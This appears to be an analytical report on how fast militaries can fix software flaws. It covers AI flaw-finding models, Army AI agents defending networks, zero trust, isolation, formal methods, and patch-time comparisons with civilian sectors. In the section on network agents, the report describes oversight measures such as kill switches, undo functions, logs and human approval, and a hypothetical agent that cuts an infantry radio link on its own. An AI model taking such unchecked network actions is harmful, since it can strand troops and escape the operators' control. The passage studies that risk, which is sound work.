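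### AI that looks for flaws and repairs them

On 12 May 2026, Stone reported for Reuters that the Pentagon was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model to find and patch flaws across the US government. Curry (2026) reported in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* that the NSA had already tried the model on Microsoft software and compared it with its other tools. Microsoft's products are a sensible place to start because most office networks run them, and one patch from Microsoft can protect them all.

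A defender can give an AI model source code, design documents and network maps that an attacker would have to steal, and can start immediately. This advantage is much smaller for weapons whose code belongs to the manufacturer.

Finding flaws is faster than fixing them. Tal Kollender, who founded a company that sells repair tools, told Fortune (2026) that a model like Mythos is in a way an "incredibly expensive alarm". Kollender has a commercial interest in this view, but the Pentagon's record supports it. The department's inspector general, DoW OIG (2026), reviewed 12 of its reports from March 2019 to May 2026 and found the same patching weaknesses recurring in several parts of the department. Of the 41 recommendations in those reports, 35 are closed. The department therefore usually fixes the problems auditors identify, but similar ones appear elsewhere.

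Katherine Sutton, a senior Pentagon cyber official, wants repairs in minutes or seconds and has suggested that days or weeks will no longer be acceptable. DefenseScoop reports that Sutton also identified the department's many legacy systems as the obstacle. Repairs that fast are plausible for a web server, but even the quick repair to the invented warship's engine controls took ten weeks, including two weeks of programming.

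A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that is critical to safety or security (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). AI-written code must also pass the same reviews and security tests as any other code. These rules are reasonable because a model can introduce a flaw while removing one. But nearly every patch to a weapon affects a critical function, so AI will save little time on these patches if it only writes the code. It might save more by identifying which functions a patch could affect, writing the tests for them, and drafting the paperwork for the security official.

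### Agents on the network, and Stanton's objection

The Army also wants AI agents that respond to attacks as they happen. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes Project Griffin, a pilot programme for agents that would read data from the Army's network sensors, decide whether an attack was under way, and respond with actions ranging from temporarily blocking traffic to patching a flaw. Administrators could set how confident the system must be before each level of response. They would also have a "master kill switch", an undo function and a full record of what the agents did. More than 100 companies applied, and by October the Army had narrowed them to two.

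A separate Army team, Task Force Lexington, has been building AI agents since April 2026. It gives them the jobs of a human cyber protection team, lets them practise on an isolated copy of the Army's network, and then puts them on the real one while people check their work. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) quotes the head of Army Cyber Command, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, saying that none "have strayed to this point". The agents' tasks have been narrow, though, so this does not show how they would behave with more freedom.

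Agents could also give attackers a new target, because an agent that can patch computers and change firewalls has the permissions an intruder wants. Wayne Sok, an Army official who works on the project, warned companies that vulnerable agents on the network would leave the Army more exposed than before.

Stanton's objection concerns agents that work as intended. Suppose an agent blocks unfamiliar traffic from a radio gateway, and the traffic is from an infantry unit that has just switched to a backup link because the enemy is jamming its usual one. In an office, the same mistake would waste somebody's afternoon, but here the infantry can no longer call for artillery or a medical helicopter, and nobody at headquarters knows why, because no person made the change. Lawrence quotes Stanton as calling this "an unacceptable risk".

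An undo function is only a partial safeguard, because the change may have cut the link that the undo command needs. Network engineers' standard precaution is to make changes that reverse themselves unless someone confirms them within a few minutes. That works well in peacetime, but a few minutes without a radio can be too long in a firefight.

Stanton still wants the military to automate, provided operators understand what an agent is doing and what else its changes may affect. Stanton suggested testing changes first on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. But the copy has to match the real network, and a military with poor records of its own equipment will struggle to build one that does.

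Doing nothing is risky too, because an intruder left alone could cut the same radio link on purpose. The best compromise is probably to let agents act freely on office computers but only give advice about links to units in combat. Griffin's adjustable thresholds would allow that, if administrators know which links serve those units.

### Delay caused by suppliers

A military that defends itself with a company's AI model also depends on its relations with that company. In early March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the two sides failed to agree on limits to military use of the company's models. It planned to remove Anthropic's main model, Claude, from its classified networks within six months. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that defence leaders had already realised how indispensable the company was and seen the risk of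 losing access to it. Two months after the designation, the department was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model while still planning to remove the company's products. According to Business Today, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said Mythos was especially useful for finding and patching flaws. He also expected rivals to catch up soon, and OpenAI's results in September suggest that he was right about this.

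A source close to Palantir, which hosts Claude on secure networks, told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that installing a replacement model is simple. It takes longer to reconnect everything around the model, get security approvals, and retrain staff who have learned to spot the old model's mistakes but not the new one's. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months". Changing models may disrupt the search for software flaws less than it disrupts summarising intelligence, because engineers can check a reported flaw by running the program.

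The government interrupted the supply again on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. It is unclear whether the Pentagon lost access, but companies that used the models to repair their own software could have. Nineteen days matters little to a twelve-year weapon programme, but it is much longer than the five-day median that Rapid7 found for exploited flaws.

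In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation. The security argument has some merit because a supplier that can alter or withdraw a model can weaken any defence that relies on it. But the argument applies to every outside supplier, and the government itself ordered both the phase-out and the June withdrawal.

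A military can guard against losing access to an AI model by approving and connecting a second one in advance. A model that runs on the military's own computers would be even safer from sudden withdrawal, but the military would have to arrange updates itself.

### Zero trust and its deadlines

Someone who logs in to an older network can often reach most of what is inside. A zero-trust network also checks whether that person needs the data they request. Engineers also divide the network into small segments, so a password stolen from a supply clerk opens the supply records and little else. These measures make each software flaw less useful to an attacker without removing it, which matters most against attackers who chain minor flaws together.

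Harper reported a military example of zero trust that Stanton gave in November. A commander in the field may decide to accept unchecked data from an outside source to act quickly. Zero trust can confine that risk to the commander's own network, because the data has to pass a security checkpoint before it enters the Pentagon's wider secret network.

The Pentagon has set dates for two levels of zero trust, a basic one that it calls "target" and an advanced one. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025) lists the dates and the number of requirements for each level. US fiscal years end on 30 September.

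| Kind of system | Basic level | Advanced level |
|---|---|---|
| Office networks, unclassified and secret | End of fiscal 2027 (91 requirements) | End of fiscal 2032 (61 more) |
| Operational technology | End of fiscal 2030, provisional (84 requirements) | End of fiscal 2033, provisional (21 requirements) |
| Weapons | About 2035 suggested in April 2025, still undecided in December 2025 | None announced by December 2025 |

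Only the 2027 zero-trust date looks firm. It still stood in November 2026. In a good early result, a network design from the Pentagon's IT agency passed 152 zero-trust exercises in 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside the Pentagon’s 2025 Cyber, Tech, Acquisition Reforms*. Slides by Randy Resnick, the Pentagon official in charge of zero trust, list dates for operational technology alongside the firmer ones but mark them as "notional" (*Zero Trust Sprint Update*, 2025). Perez reported for MeriTalk that the guidance for that technology contains no deadline.

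The 2035 date for zero trust in weapons was only a placeholder. In Breaking Defense's *DoD floats 2035 as goal for zero trust in weapons systems* (2025), Resnick suggested "35 and beyond" and doubted that zero trust made sense for every weapon. There are good technical reasons for this doubt. The computers in a missile may exchange thousands of messages a second, and an old processor may have no capacity left to check each one. Cutting off a suspicious device is also dangerous when it controls physical equipment. Resnick pointed out that shutting down a water or power control because it is under attack is "a denial of service on yourself".

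Lucian Niemeyer and Tatyana Bolton, both former defence officials, argued in DefenseScoop's *The Pentagon’s cyber malaise* that a ten-year deadline invites adversaries to attack before it arrives. Both lead organisations that promote the security of operational technology, so they were not neutral. But some of their proposals would cost little and need no new technology, such as including operational technology in the Pentagon's existing vulnerability-tracking programme and cyber readiness inspections. Bringing the 2035 deadline forward would do less, because the work would still have to wait for engineers and for ships to come into port.

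The reported breach of Cloud One, a platform the Air Force built on zero-trust principles, shows how zero trust can fail. Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, cites a source who said that intruders used a software flaw to reach the control plane, from which administrators run the whole platform. The Pentagon has not officially confirmed the breach. If the account is right, the zero-trust checks did not help much because the intruders got into the software that manages the system.

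John Kindervag, who devised zero trust, told Bernstein that when a zero-trust system fails, "it's a policy failure in some part of the process". He was not speaking specifically about Cloud One. Taken literally, his statement means that no breach could count as evidence against zero trust, because every breach would be blamed on a mistake in applying it. A fairer test is whether intruders get less far than on an ordinary network, but nobody has published that comparison for Cloud One.

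Zero trust also needs trained operators. Stanton said it was "a dream" to hand a complex zero-trust network to a military command and expect it to cope without training. A badly written rule, like an agent's mistake, can lock out a legitimate user, and in wartime people constantly change units, devices and locations.

### Isolation and manual fallback

Disconnecting a system can take minutes if someone has the authority to order it. Disconnection works best for base equipment and parts of nuclear command, because they can do much of their work without outside data. An air-defence network cannot stay disconnected for long, since its crews need the shared radar picture.

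Owners may also be wrong about what is isolated. An Air Force official quoted in the Association of Defense Communities' *Air Force Moving Forward with Zero Trust Cyber Policy from Pentagon* (2025) said that operational technology is "typically not connected, so you can't see them every day". But Resnick said in Breaking Defense's *As adversaries attack, Pentagon's zero trust office shifts focus* that such equipment often connects to office networks or the internet, and that an intruder could use it to "swim upstream" into those networks. Both are probably right about different bases. The worst case is a base that stops watching its pumps because it wrongly believes they are isolated.

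Partial isolation avoids some of these problems. In April 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer posted guidance for old operational technology that recommends dividing it into zones with controlled links between them. A link can be physically one-way, so a ship's engine controls could send temperatures and fuel readings to the rest of the ship but receive no commands from it. The link would also block updates, so a technician would have to carry them aboard.

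Filtering the link also leaves the old computer unchanged. Defense Daily points out that installing ordinary security software can make an industrial controller fail. A separate device in front of the controller can block dangerous commands without using the controller's memory.

Isolation can also protect the means of recovery. *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reports that the NotPetya attack of 2017 destroyed 50,000 computers at the shipping company Maersk in seven minutes. *Wired* reported that Maersk rebuilt its network from a copy of a crucial directory on a computer in Ghana. The copy survived only because a power cut had taken the computer offline. A navy can deliberately keep tested, offline copies of each ship's software on board. Setting this up would take weeks rather than years, and would shorten recovery even from attacks that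 exploit flaws nobody has found yet.

If the computers stay down, crews can open valves by hand, plot positions on paper, and send messages by land line, as Ukraine's army did after the Viasat attack. Writing these procedures takes weeks, but carrying them out well takes regular practice and enough people, and the US Navy has spent decades shrinking its crews. People can't do some tasks manually. Many modern fighters are unstable in the air without their flight computers, and no human can guide an interceptor to an incoming missile.

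A military can also move network and command services to another region. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters* that the US Army did this for the first time before the 2026 war with Iran, to support its Middle East hub. Such a move helps if missiles or hackers knock out the local centre, but less so if both centres run software with the same flaw.

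### Parts that can be replaced separately

A modular system lets its owner replace a vulnerable component instead of waiting for the manufacturer to repair it. The U.S. Army is trying to make both parts and suppliers replaceable in its next command system. In *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control*, Army officials say they can adjust the companies and capabilities involved as prototypes succeed or fail, and can add components later. These are plans for prototypes, so they do not show how quickly the Army could replace a component that thousands of soldiers already use.

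Modularity mostly comes too late to protect current weapons. Engineers have to design the standard connections in from the start, or the military has to pay for a major refit, and the whole weapon still has to be tested after a module is replaced. If ten kinds of aircraft share a radio module, one patch can protect them all, but an exploit may also work on all of them until the patch arrives. The reform of November 2025 favours modular designs, so it will help later weapons much more than current ones.

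### Software with a mathematical proof

Testing can show only that a program works for the inputs tried, and a program that reads a single 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible inputs. With formal methods, engineers treat the program as mathematics. They state exactly what it must always or never do, such as never writing outside its own part of memory, and then prove that no input can make it break that rule. A computer checks each step of the proof.

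The US military's research agency, DARPA, tried formal methods on aircraft between 2012 and 2016 in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems project. The engineers began with a small quadcopter drone. In a 2017 demonstration, a team of hackers tried and failed to break into the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. Albon quotes Darren Cofer, an engineer whose company worked on the project, as saying it showed that formal methods could remove important vulnerabilities "from embedded systems in real aircraft".

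The result is impressive compared with ordinary weapons, which testers often broke into with little effort. But the test involved only one team and one aircraft, and a proof covers only the parts and rules that the engineers included. It also assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes, and it would not stop an attacker with a valid password, who would break none of the rules.

By 2025 some of the tools had reached official weapon programmes, but the military had been slow to adopt the method and still made limited use of it. Kathleen Fisher, who ran the DARPA office responsible, blamed "learned helplessness": officials assumed that software would always have flaws, and paid billions to fix them after attacks. Cost is a more likely reason for many programmes. Writing proofs requires rare specialists, and changing the program can mean redoing part of the proof. AI could lower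 that cost considerably, because models have become good at writing proofs that a computer can check. People would still have to decide what the software should be proved never to do, and the proof would not reveal a mistake in that decision.

Engineers could protect an existing weapon by putting a small filter, built from verified software, in front of its old computer and leaving the old code alone. Another DARPA project, SafeDocs, works on parsers, the code that converts incoming data into a usable form. Malformed messages often do their damage in this code. A third project, Assured Micro Patching, aims to make small repairs to programs whose source code is missing. Both projects could help legacy systems within years, though each repair would still need tests on the real equipment.

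### How far Ukraine's example carries over

Ukraine has shown that forces adapt much faster when they are losing people. Its drone makers have changed radio frequencies and control software within weeks, sometimes days, of meeting new Russian jamming. When jamming became too strong, both sides began controlling some drones through fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. Dave Tremper, then the Pentagon's director of electronic warfare, said in 2022 that SpaceX had countered Russian jamming of its Starlink satellite internet service with a software change by the next day.

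Cheap drones suit this pace. A small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars, so losing a few to a bad update is affordable, and the pilot can tell the programmer what went wrong the same evening. A bad update to a warship can endanger hundreds of sailors, and the programmer may not hear about it for weeks. Starlink's engineers also controlled the satellites and the software, and had designed them for frequent updates.

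Engineers have adapted old, complex aircraft quickly in some ways. Ukraine's Soviet-built fighters began firing American missiles in 2022, within months of the invasion. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said in 2024 that pilots controlled many of the Western weapons from a tablet in the cockpit. The tablet let engineers bypass the aircraft's software instead of rewriting it. Also in 2024, a US Air Force unit reprogrammed the electronic-warfare equipment on F-16s bound for Ukraine. This was possible because information about enemy radars is separate from the software that flies the aircraft.

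These examples suggest that a military can change a complex platform quickly if the change stays outside the safety-critical code. That would include a filter in front of the engine controls, but not a repair inside them. Ukraine's engineers were also mostly adding abilities, and a hurried addition that works in battle may still contain new vulnerabilities. An army fighting for survival may reasonably accept that risk.

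American forces have worked at a similar pace on simpler software. During the war with Iran, technical experts working alongside staff at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, prototyped dozens of apps (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). Putting programmers next to users would probably help weapon programmes too, but it would not shorten the tests at sea.

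### Weeks, years and decades

The times below are rough estimates, apart from the official zero-trust dates, and assume that the money and authority are available.

| Time needed | Measures | Systems they suit best |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks | Disconnecting or filtering links, replacing default passwords, keeping offline copies, searching for flaws with AI | Office networks and base equipment, with the simplest steps also possible on many weapons |
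| Years | Zero trust, patches to safety-critical code, verified filters, a second approved AI supplier, well-practised manual fallback | Office networks by 2027 and base equipment from about 2030, with weapons taking longer |
| Decades | Modular computers and verified software throughout a fleet | Weapons and nuclear command systems |

The Navy could disconnect the warship's vulnerable engine controls from the rest of the ship's network within days of the tester's report. It could fit a filter at the next port visit if it had already designed and tested one. The patch would arrive between ten weeks and more than two years after the report, and computers that are easy to replace might not come until the next class of ship. Until the filter or the patch arrives, the crew would have to monitor and run the engines from the engine room, which is safe only if the Navy has kept enough sailors aboard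 who know how.

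## Are militaries the slowest defenders?

A defender can be slow to patch known flaws, retire equipment the maker no longer supports, or replace systems. A defender that is slow at one of these is not always slow at the others. For example, a hospital might patch its office computers within a week but rely on a scanner that last received an update ten years ago.

Patch time depends heavily on how it is measured. Suppose an organisation patches 80 of its 100 computers in a week and the other 20 after a year. The median patch time is a week, the average is 79 days, and the time to patch every computer is a year. The last figure matters most if an attacker needs only one unpatched computer to get in.

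The share of unsupported equipment is a useful measure for office software, whose makers announce when they will stop issuing patches. It is less useful for weapons, because a manufacturer may keep supporting an old missile for as long as the military pays. A weapon can therefore be officially supported and still be very hard to change.

Replacement time matters most when the old computers can no longer be patched. Major US weapons that have not yet been delivered are expected to take just over twelve years on average.

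### What the civilian figures show

In the broadest comparison of sectors, *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region*, the credit-rating agency Moody's (2026) used internet scans of about 9,500 companies and public bodies to look for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In an average month of 2025, fewer than a third of banks and utilities had such a flaw that had been visible for at least 45 days, compared with more than 60 percent of telecommunications companies and educational institutions. The scans cover only computers that face the internet, so they miss most of the systems that run a power station, and the sample includes no armed forces.

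Civilian defenders are also fairly slow. In Moody's sample, it took 87 days for half of the exploited flaws to disappear from view. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* puts the median time for a complete repair at 43 days, up from 32 the year before, and reports that organisations completely fixed only 26 percent of exploited flaws in 2025. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, by the security company Qualys, uses data from more than 10,000 organisations and reports that 63 percent of critical exploited flaws were still open after a week and about 12 percent after 90 days. One flaw in Cisco's network software took an average of 263 days to fix.

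By these standards, the invented warship repair would be unremarkable in the quick case, at ten weeks, but well outside the normal range in the slow case, at 122 weeks.

Rankings of civilian sectors can contradict each other, depending on what is measured. Check Point's *What the 2026 Exposure Gap Report Reveals About Remediation* (2026) reports that utilities took about 12.6 hours on average to deal with a confirmed exposure. But older figures from Black Duck, a company that tests web applications, show utilities taking 107 days to close critical flaws on small sites and 876 days on medium-sized ones. Tenable, another security company, found energy and utilities among the three slowest sectors to fix one exploited flaw in Cisco equipment. These companies measured different flaws in different customers' systems, and none of the figures shows how long a utility takes to patch the computers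 that control physical equipment such as valves.

Technology companies are almost as hard to rank. Synack's *The 2026 State of Vulnerabilities Report* (2026), based on flaws that its testers found for customers, found that technology firms took an average of 98 days to fix a critical flaw, compared with 36 days in finance. Moody's, however, found that software companies had one of the shortest median repair times. A large technology company can probably patch its own cloud service very quickly, but the published averages also include many smaller firms with complicated products.

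The evidence on banks and hospitals is more consistent. Banks do well in figures from Moody's, Synack and Black Duck, probably because regulators supervise them closely. Hospitals look slow. Cobalt (2025), which sells security tests, found health care relatively good at preventing serious flaws but among the slowest of 13 industries at fixing them. Check Point's average for health care was 158 hours, more than twelve times its figure for utilities.

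### What is missing on the military side

The US military publishes detailed criticism of its patching but no average patch time. DoW OIG counts more than 15,000 military networks and cloud environments, with over 3.2 million connected devices. Its summary of past audits criticises late patches but does not give how many days they took. In one example, the Pentagon's IT agency was offering staff mobile apps with known flaws, including an Android app flaw that had been public since August 2020.

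The best figures for military bases come from the US Air Force. NSA specialists looked for flaws in the control systems of 29 installations between July 2019 and September 2021. In May 2026, more than four and a half years after the last of these assessments, DoW OIG's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (2026) reported on five of the bases. Officials there had fixed some of the high-risk and significant-risk flaws the auditors sampled, partly fixed others, made plans to deal with others, and taken no action on the rest. All five bases lacked staff with the necessary cyber skills. The public version leaves out the number of flaws in each group, so it shows that some repairs were very slow but not whether such delays were typical.

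In the table, "gap" means no comparable public figure is available. The figures come from different measures, so they cannot be used to rank the rows.

| Defender | Time to patch a known flaw | Share of equipment without maker's support | Time to replace a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military office networks | Gap | Gap | Gap for the average, but two British inventory systems are nearly 40 years old |
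| Military base equipment | Years for some flaws at US air bases | Gap | Gap |
| Weapons | Gap for the average, 13 to 17 months expected for one F-35 maintenance system update to reach the last units | Gap | Just over 12 years (US average for programmes yet to deliver) |
| NC3 | Gap | Gap | About 15 years from the first AEHF satellite launch to the full switch from Milstar |
| Electric and water utilities | 12.6 hours (Check Point) to 876 days (Black Duck) | Gap | Gap |
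| Hospitals | 158 hours (Check Point, all health care) | Gap | Gap |
| Banks | 36 days (Synack, all finance) | Gap | Gap |
| Technology companies | 98 days (Synack) | Gap | Gap |
| Civil government | 52 days (Synack) | About 30 percent of software at one UK ministry | More than a decade at the same ministry |

The figures for the UK environment ministry are a few years old and come from ITPro's *Defra's legacy software problem 'threatens' UK gov cyber security until 2030*. The British inventory systems belong to the Army and the Navy, according to Computer Weekly's *Ancient MoD IT systems could cause supply issues for frontline troops*.

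### Why militaries might be the slowest

Weapons stay in service for a long time, and their software must be certified before it can change, but airliners also fly for decades with certified software. According to US government guidance cited by Moody's, factories and utilities patch industrial equipment slowly because they have to test each update at length and wait for a maintenance period, and there may be no update for an old machine. Weapons have the same problems, but more severely.

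Secrecy is a more distinctive handicap for militaries. Thousands of outside researchers look for flaws in Microsoft's products and report them, and any customer can read about the fixes. Only a small number of people with clearances can find and fix a flaw in a missile's guidance computer.

The market is also unusually small. Microsoft can spread the cost of a patch over a huge number of customers, while the maker of a warship's engine controls may have only one. That customer has few other suppliers to choose from, because US defence companies merged on a large scale in the 1990s. *Comparison of Defense Acquisition Efficiency in the United States and China* (Fiorelli, 2025), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, links the mergers partly to a 1993 Pentagon decision to reimburse some restructuring costs. It also reports that the number of government acquisition staff fell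 by 14 percent between 1998 and 2008, although defence spending was rising.

Size adds to the difficulty. Moody's found that among the tenth of organisations with the most internet-facing systems, 78 percent had an old exploited flaw, compared with 7.2 percent of those with the fewest. A military with 15,000 networks will almost certainly have some overdue patches even if most of its administrators install them quickly.

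### What militaries have that other defenders lack

Rich militaries have far more money than any hospital or water company. The United States spent about $997 billion on defence in 2024, according to The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026). These militaries also have trained cyber units and intelligence agencies that spy on the attackers. NSA specialists visited 29 Air Force installations, which a small water company could hardly expect.

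The visits also show how an advantage can be wasted. MeriTalk reports that most owners of the affected control systems were never told about flaws they could have addressed. Officials at some bases did nothing because they misunderstood what the assessments covered. The bases also had no one who could fix the flaws that the money had paid to find.

Military commanders can order people to change passwords or disconnect a system, while a hospital's IT manager may have to persuade doctors who work for someone else. This authority helps most when the fix is simple. It can't supply a missing patch or give a civil engineer five years of experience with control systems.

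The strongest arguments in the military's favour may be isolation and practice. Many weapons have no direct internet connection, so an unpatched flaw is less exposed than the same flaw in a bank's website. Forces also rehearse fighting with jammed radios and broken equipment. An official told MeriTalk that the Navy's cyber security programme for ship systems includes training, standard responses to attacks and regular red-team tests. A bank that loses its payment system has few comparable fallbacks, since it can't settle millions of payments on paper.

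Moody's found no clear relationship between average repair speed and the frequency of breaches, and suggests that a few serious flaws left open for a long time do more of the damage. A military that patches slowly but quickly isolates its most dangerous flaws could therefore be safer than a company that patches quickly on average but has forgotten some of its servers. The Air Force audit is worrying because assessors had rated some of the flaws that stayed open for years as high or significant risks.

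### Dependence on civilian utilities, ports and telecoms

A military may recover no faster than the civilian services it needs. Suppose a cyber attack disables an army's planning computers, along with the railway and port that one of its brigades needs to go overseas. The army restores its computers in two days, but the railway takes five and the port takes 21. The brigade waits 21 days, and halving the army's repair time would not shorten the wait. A second port could help a great deal if it did not run the same vulnerable software.

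A military deployment can be unreliable even when each service it depends on is reliable. If it needs electricity, fuel, water, telecommunications and rail, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of working, the chance that all five work is about 77 percent. A base with its own generators and water tanks can do better for a while. These figures are only illustrative, and a single attack on equipment that several services share could make those services more likely to fail together.

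Bases in the United States get almost all of these services from outside suppliers, most of them private companies. In *The Pentagon’s Operational Technology Problem*, Dempsey and Grotto (2025) examined contracts with electric utilities and found a clause on protecting the suppliers' office networks but none on protecting the computers that control the power. The Pentagon has a large certification programme for contractors' office networks because those networks hold sensitive military information. The programme doesn't cover a utility's switches and sensors because they hold few secrets, although a base may need them more than it needs the office networks.

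Regulation also leaves gaps. Federal rules for the main electricity grid do not cover the local lines that supply many bases, and the rules for gas pipelines do not cover the final stretch to the customer. Water companies have practically no federal cyber security rules. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed some in 2023 but withdrew them after state attorneys general and the water industry sued.

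The Pentagon has tried to reduce its dependence on the public grid by generating power on its bases. This protects a base if the grid fails, but not necessarily from hackers. The Marine Corps found that a contractor had installed internet-capable, Chinese-made batteries in one base's new energy grid. Dempsey and Grotto argue that the Pentagon should first list the control devices it relies on and then write security requirements into its contracts. They concede that military suppliers might be better isolated than they suspect, but point out that nobody knows without an inventory. Their proposal seems sensible, though a base is only one customer of its utility, and a small rural cooperative may need the Pentagon to pay for the work.

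Telecommunications and shipping companies may be more vulnerable than militaries. Moody's found that telecoms companies were more likely than most to have old flaws that attackers have exploited, and slower to fix them. Tenable put shipping and transportation among the three sectors slowest to fix the Cisco flaw. Volt Typhoon kept its access to some US infrastructure companies for at least five years, which suggests that those companies were also slow to notice intruders. Space operations have a similar problem because, as a deputy director at US Space Command told MeriTalk, their control equipment has become more connected to commercial systems.

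### China, Russia, Britain and smaller states

Americans often describe Chinese procurement as much faster than their own. In 2022 a US Air Force general named Holt said it was five to six times faster, and articles such as The War Zone's *China Acquiring New Weapons Five Times Faster Than U.S. Warns Top Official* spread the claim widely. *China's weapons acquisition cycle 5-6x faster than the United States* (Lofgren, 2022) shows that Holt was more cautious than the headlines. He began the remark with "I would tell you anecdotally", so the figure is an anecdotal estimate rather than a measurement.

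The figures in Fiorelli's thesis favor China on some measures and the United States on others. China launched 26 destroyers of one type between 2012 and 2022, while the United States launched 13 of its closest equivalent. But 753 American F-35 fighters entered service in six years, compared with 195 Chinese J-20s. A Chinese missile took about seven years from the start of development to its first successful test flight, and a comparable American one took about five and a half. The ship and aircraft figures measure production, so they do not show how quickly either country can design something new. The thesis also cites other research showing that some recent Chinese weapons spent 10 to 20 years in development, testing and fielding. The American average of just over twelve years would fall within that range.

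China appears to get a lot for its money. The Star lists aircraft-carrier catapults, stealth fighters and hypersonic weapons among China's advances of the past decade, and gives the country's official 2026 defence budget as about $277 billion, though official Chinese figures may omit some spending. In October 2025 the think tank CNAS judged that US modernisation was stuck in a "developmental cul-de-sac" while China gained ground. The Council on Foreign Relations report *Out of Ammo* also stresses China's speed and calls for less American red tape. The country's new ships and aircraft are real, though people who want to reform US procurement have a reason to emphasise China's speed.

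China's patch times and its share of unsupported equipment are unknown, and having new equipment does not mean that it repairs its software quickly. Fiorelli describes centralised decisions as a Chinese strength, and monopolies and a fragmented bureaucracy as weaknesses. Centralised decisions could speed up an urgent patch, but the monopolies and bureaucracy could delay it.

Secrecy can distort comparisons between the United States and China in either direction. Far more American failures are published, because US auditors report them and analysts discuss them freely. The analyst Haelig, for example, told The Cipher Brief that the US military still largely consists of the systems it took to war in the 1990s and early 2000s. No Chinese auditor publishes an equivalent of GAO's reports, so American forces look worse than they would if both countries were equally open. Fiorelli, whose thesis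 gives points for good practices such as holding contractors to account, worries that missing information could instead make China score too low. The thesis concludes that the United States is more efficient overall and China cheaper, but it relies on English-language sources and a simple scoring system.

Even less is public about Russian repair times. Russia has sent refurbished T-62 tanks, a design from around 1960, to Ukraine. But a tank that old has little software to attack, and its age isn't evidence of how quickly Russia can patch an air-defence radar.

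Britain is the most open of the other countries considered here, and its problems look much like the American ones. The National Audit Office (2025), the British government's auditor, reported that of 47 major defence projects, the government had rated 12 red, 27 amber and three green. Red means that success looks unachievable without major changes. The Ministry of Defence also had 11 red-rated IT systems, the most of any department, according to TechRadar's *UK Ministry of Defense has the worst rated IT security in Whitehall*. The next department had six. These counts don't account for how many systems each department has, and a department with more systems will tend to have more red-rated ones.

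The British Ministry of Defence has known about its old technology since at least 2019, when it estimated that updating or replacing it would cost £11.7 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The Digital Strategy for Defence* (2022). That was more than two and a half times the ministry's estimated digital spending for 2021–22. The Stack later reported a shortage of cyber skills and a red rating for MODNET Evolve, one of the ministry's main IT programmes. Britain is a much smaller military power than the United States, so a huge bureaucracy cannot fully explain slow change.

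Small states might update their systems faster in some ways and slower in others. A navy with three ships can update all of them during one stay in port, and its officers may know every system firsthand. But if it bought the ships abroad, it may have to wait while the manufacturer serves a larger customer first. Ukraine's drone program shows that a smaller state can work quickly on equipment it designs itself, but not how fast it could patch an imported missile battery.

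### Which military systems are slowest

Militaries are probably not the slowest at defending their office networks. These networks use ordinary commercial software, and many civilian organisations take months to patch theirs. The audits show that the US military performs worse than it should, but they don't give patch times, so they cannot show that it performs worse than hospitals or telecoms companies.

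Equipment on military bases seems about as hard to patch as the equipment of civilian utilities, because much of it is the same. The Air Force's record is poor, though, and utilities may do better because running control systems is their main business. Nobody has published the figures needed to compare the two.

Weapons are more likely than any of the civilian systems in the table to be the slowest to repair. Certification, secrecy, reliance on a single buyer and long absences from port or base all slow their repair, while most civilian equipment has only one or two of these problems. This judgement rests mainly on how the repair process works and on American examples such as the F-35. It may not hold for an urgent flaw that leaders decide to fix regardless of expense.

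Nuclear command systems are among the slowest to replace. The E-4B command aircraft, for example, has been in use since the 1970s. People outside the governments that run these systems don't know whether they are also slow to patch. They may be patched faster than ordinary weapons because leaders care more about them, or more slowly because every change needs more checks.

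## How slow defence affects the time a first mover has to disable a rival

Weapon planners have to guess what enemies will be able to do decades later. The US Navy intends to keep its Columbia-class submarines in service until late this century. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, compares defence programmes and scientific progress to "two separate clocks". Planners could rely on the two keeping time with each other as long as science advanced at a fairly predictable pace, but the paper argues that AI will end this.

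Generous and colleagues take their examples from science rather than warfare. Between 1994 and 2016, predictions of the shapes of the most complex proteins improved from about 14 to 32 percent accuracy. At that rate, they would not have matched those of the AI model AlphaFold until the 2070s. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations, a gain that faster chips alone would not have delivered until 2045. These are hand-picked successes, and in November 2025 Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority. They also propose a large new AI facility for laboratories like their own, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But searching for software flaws suits AI for a reason they give: a computer can make a huge number of attempts with little effort and easily check whether any of them worked.

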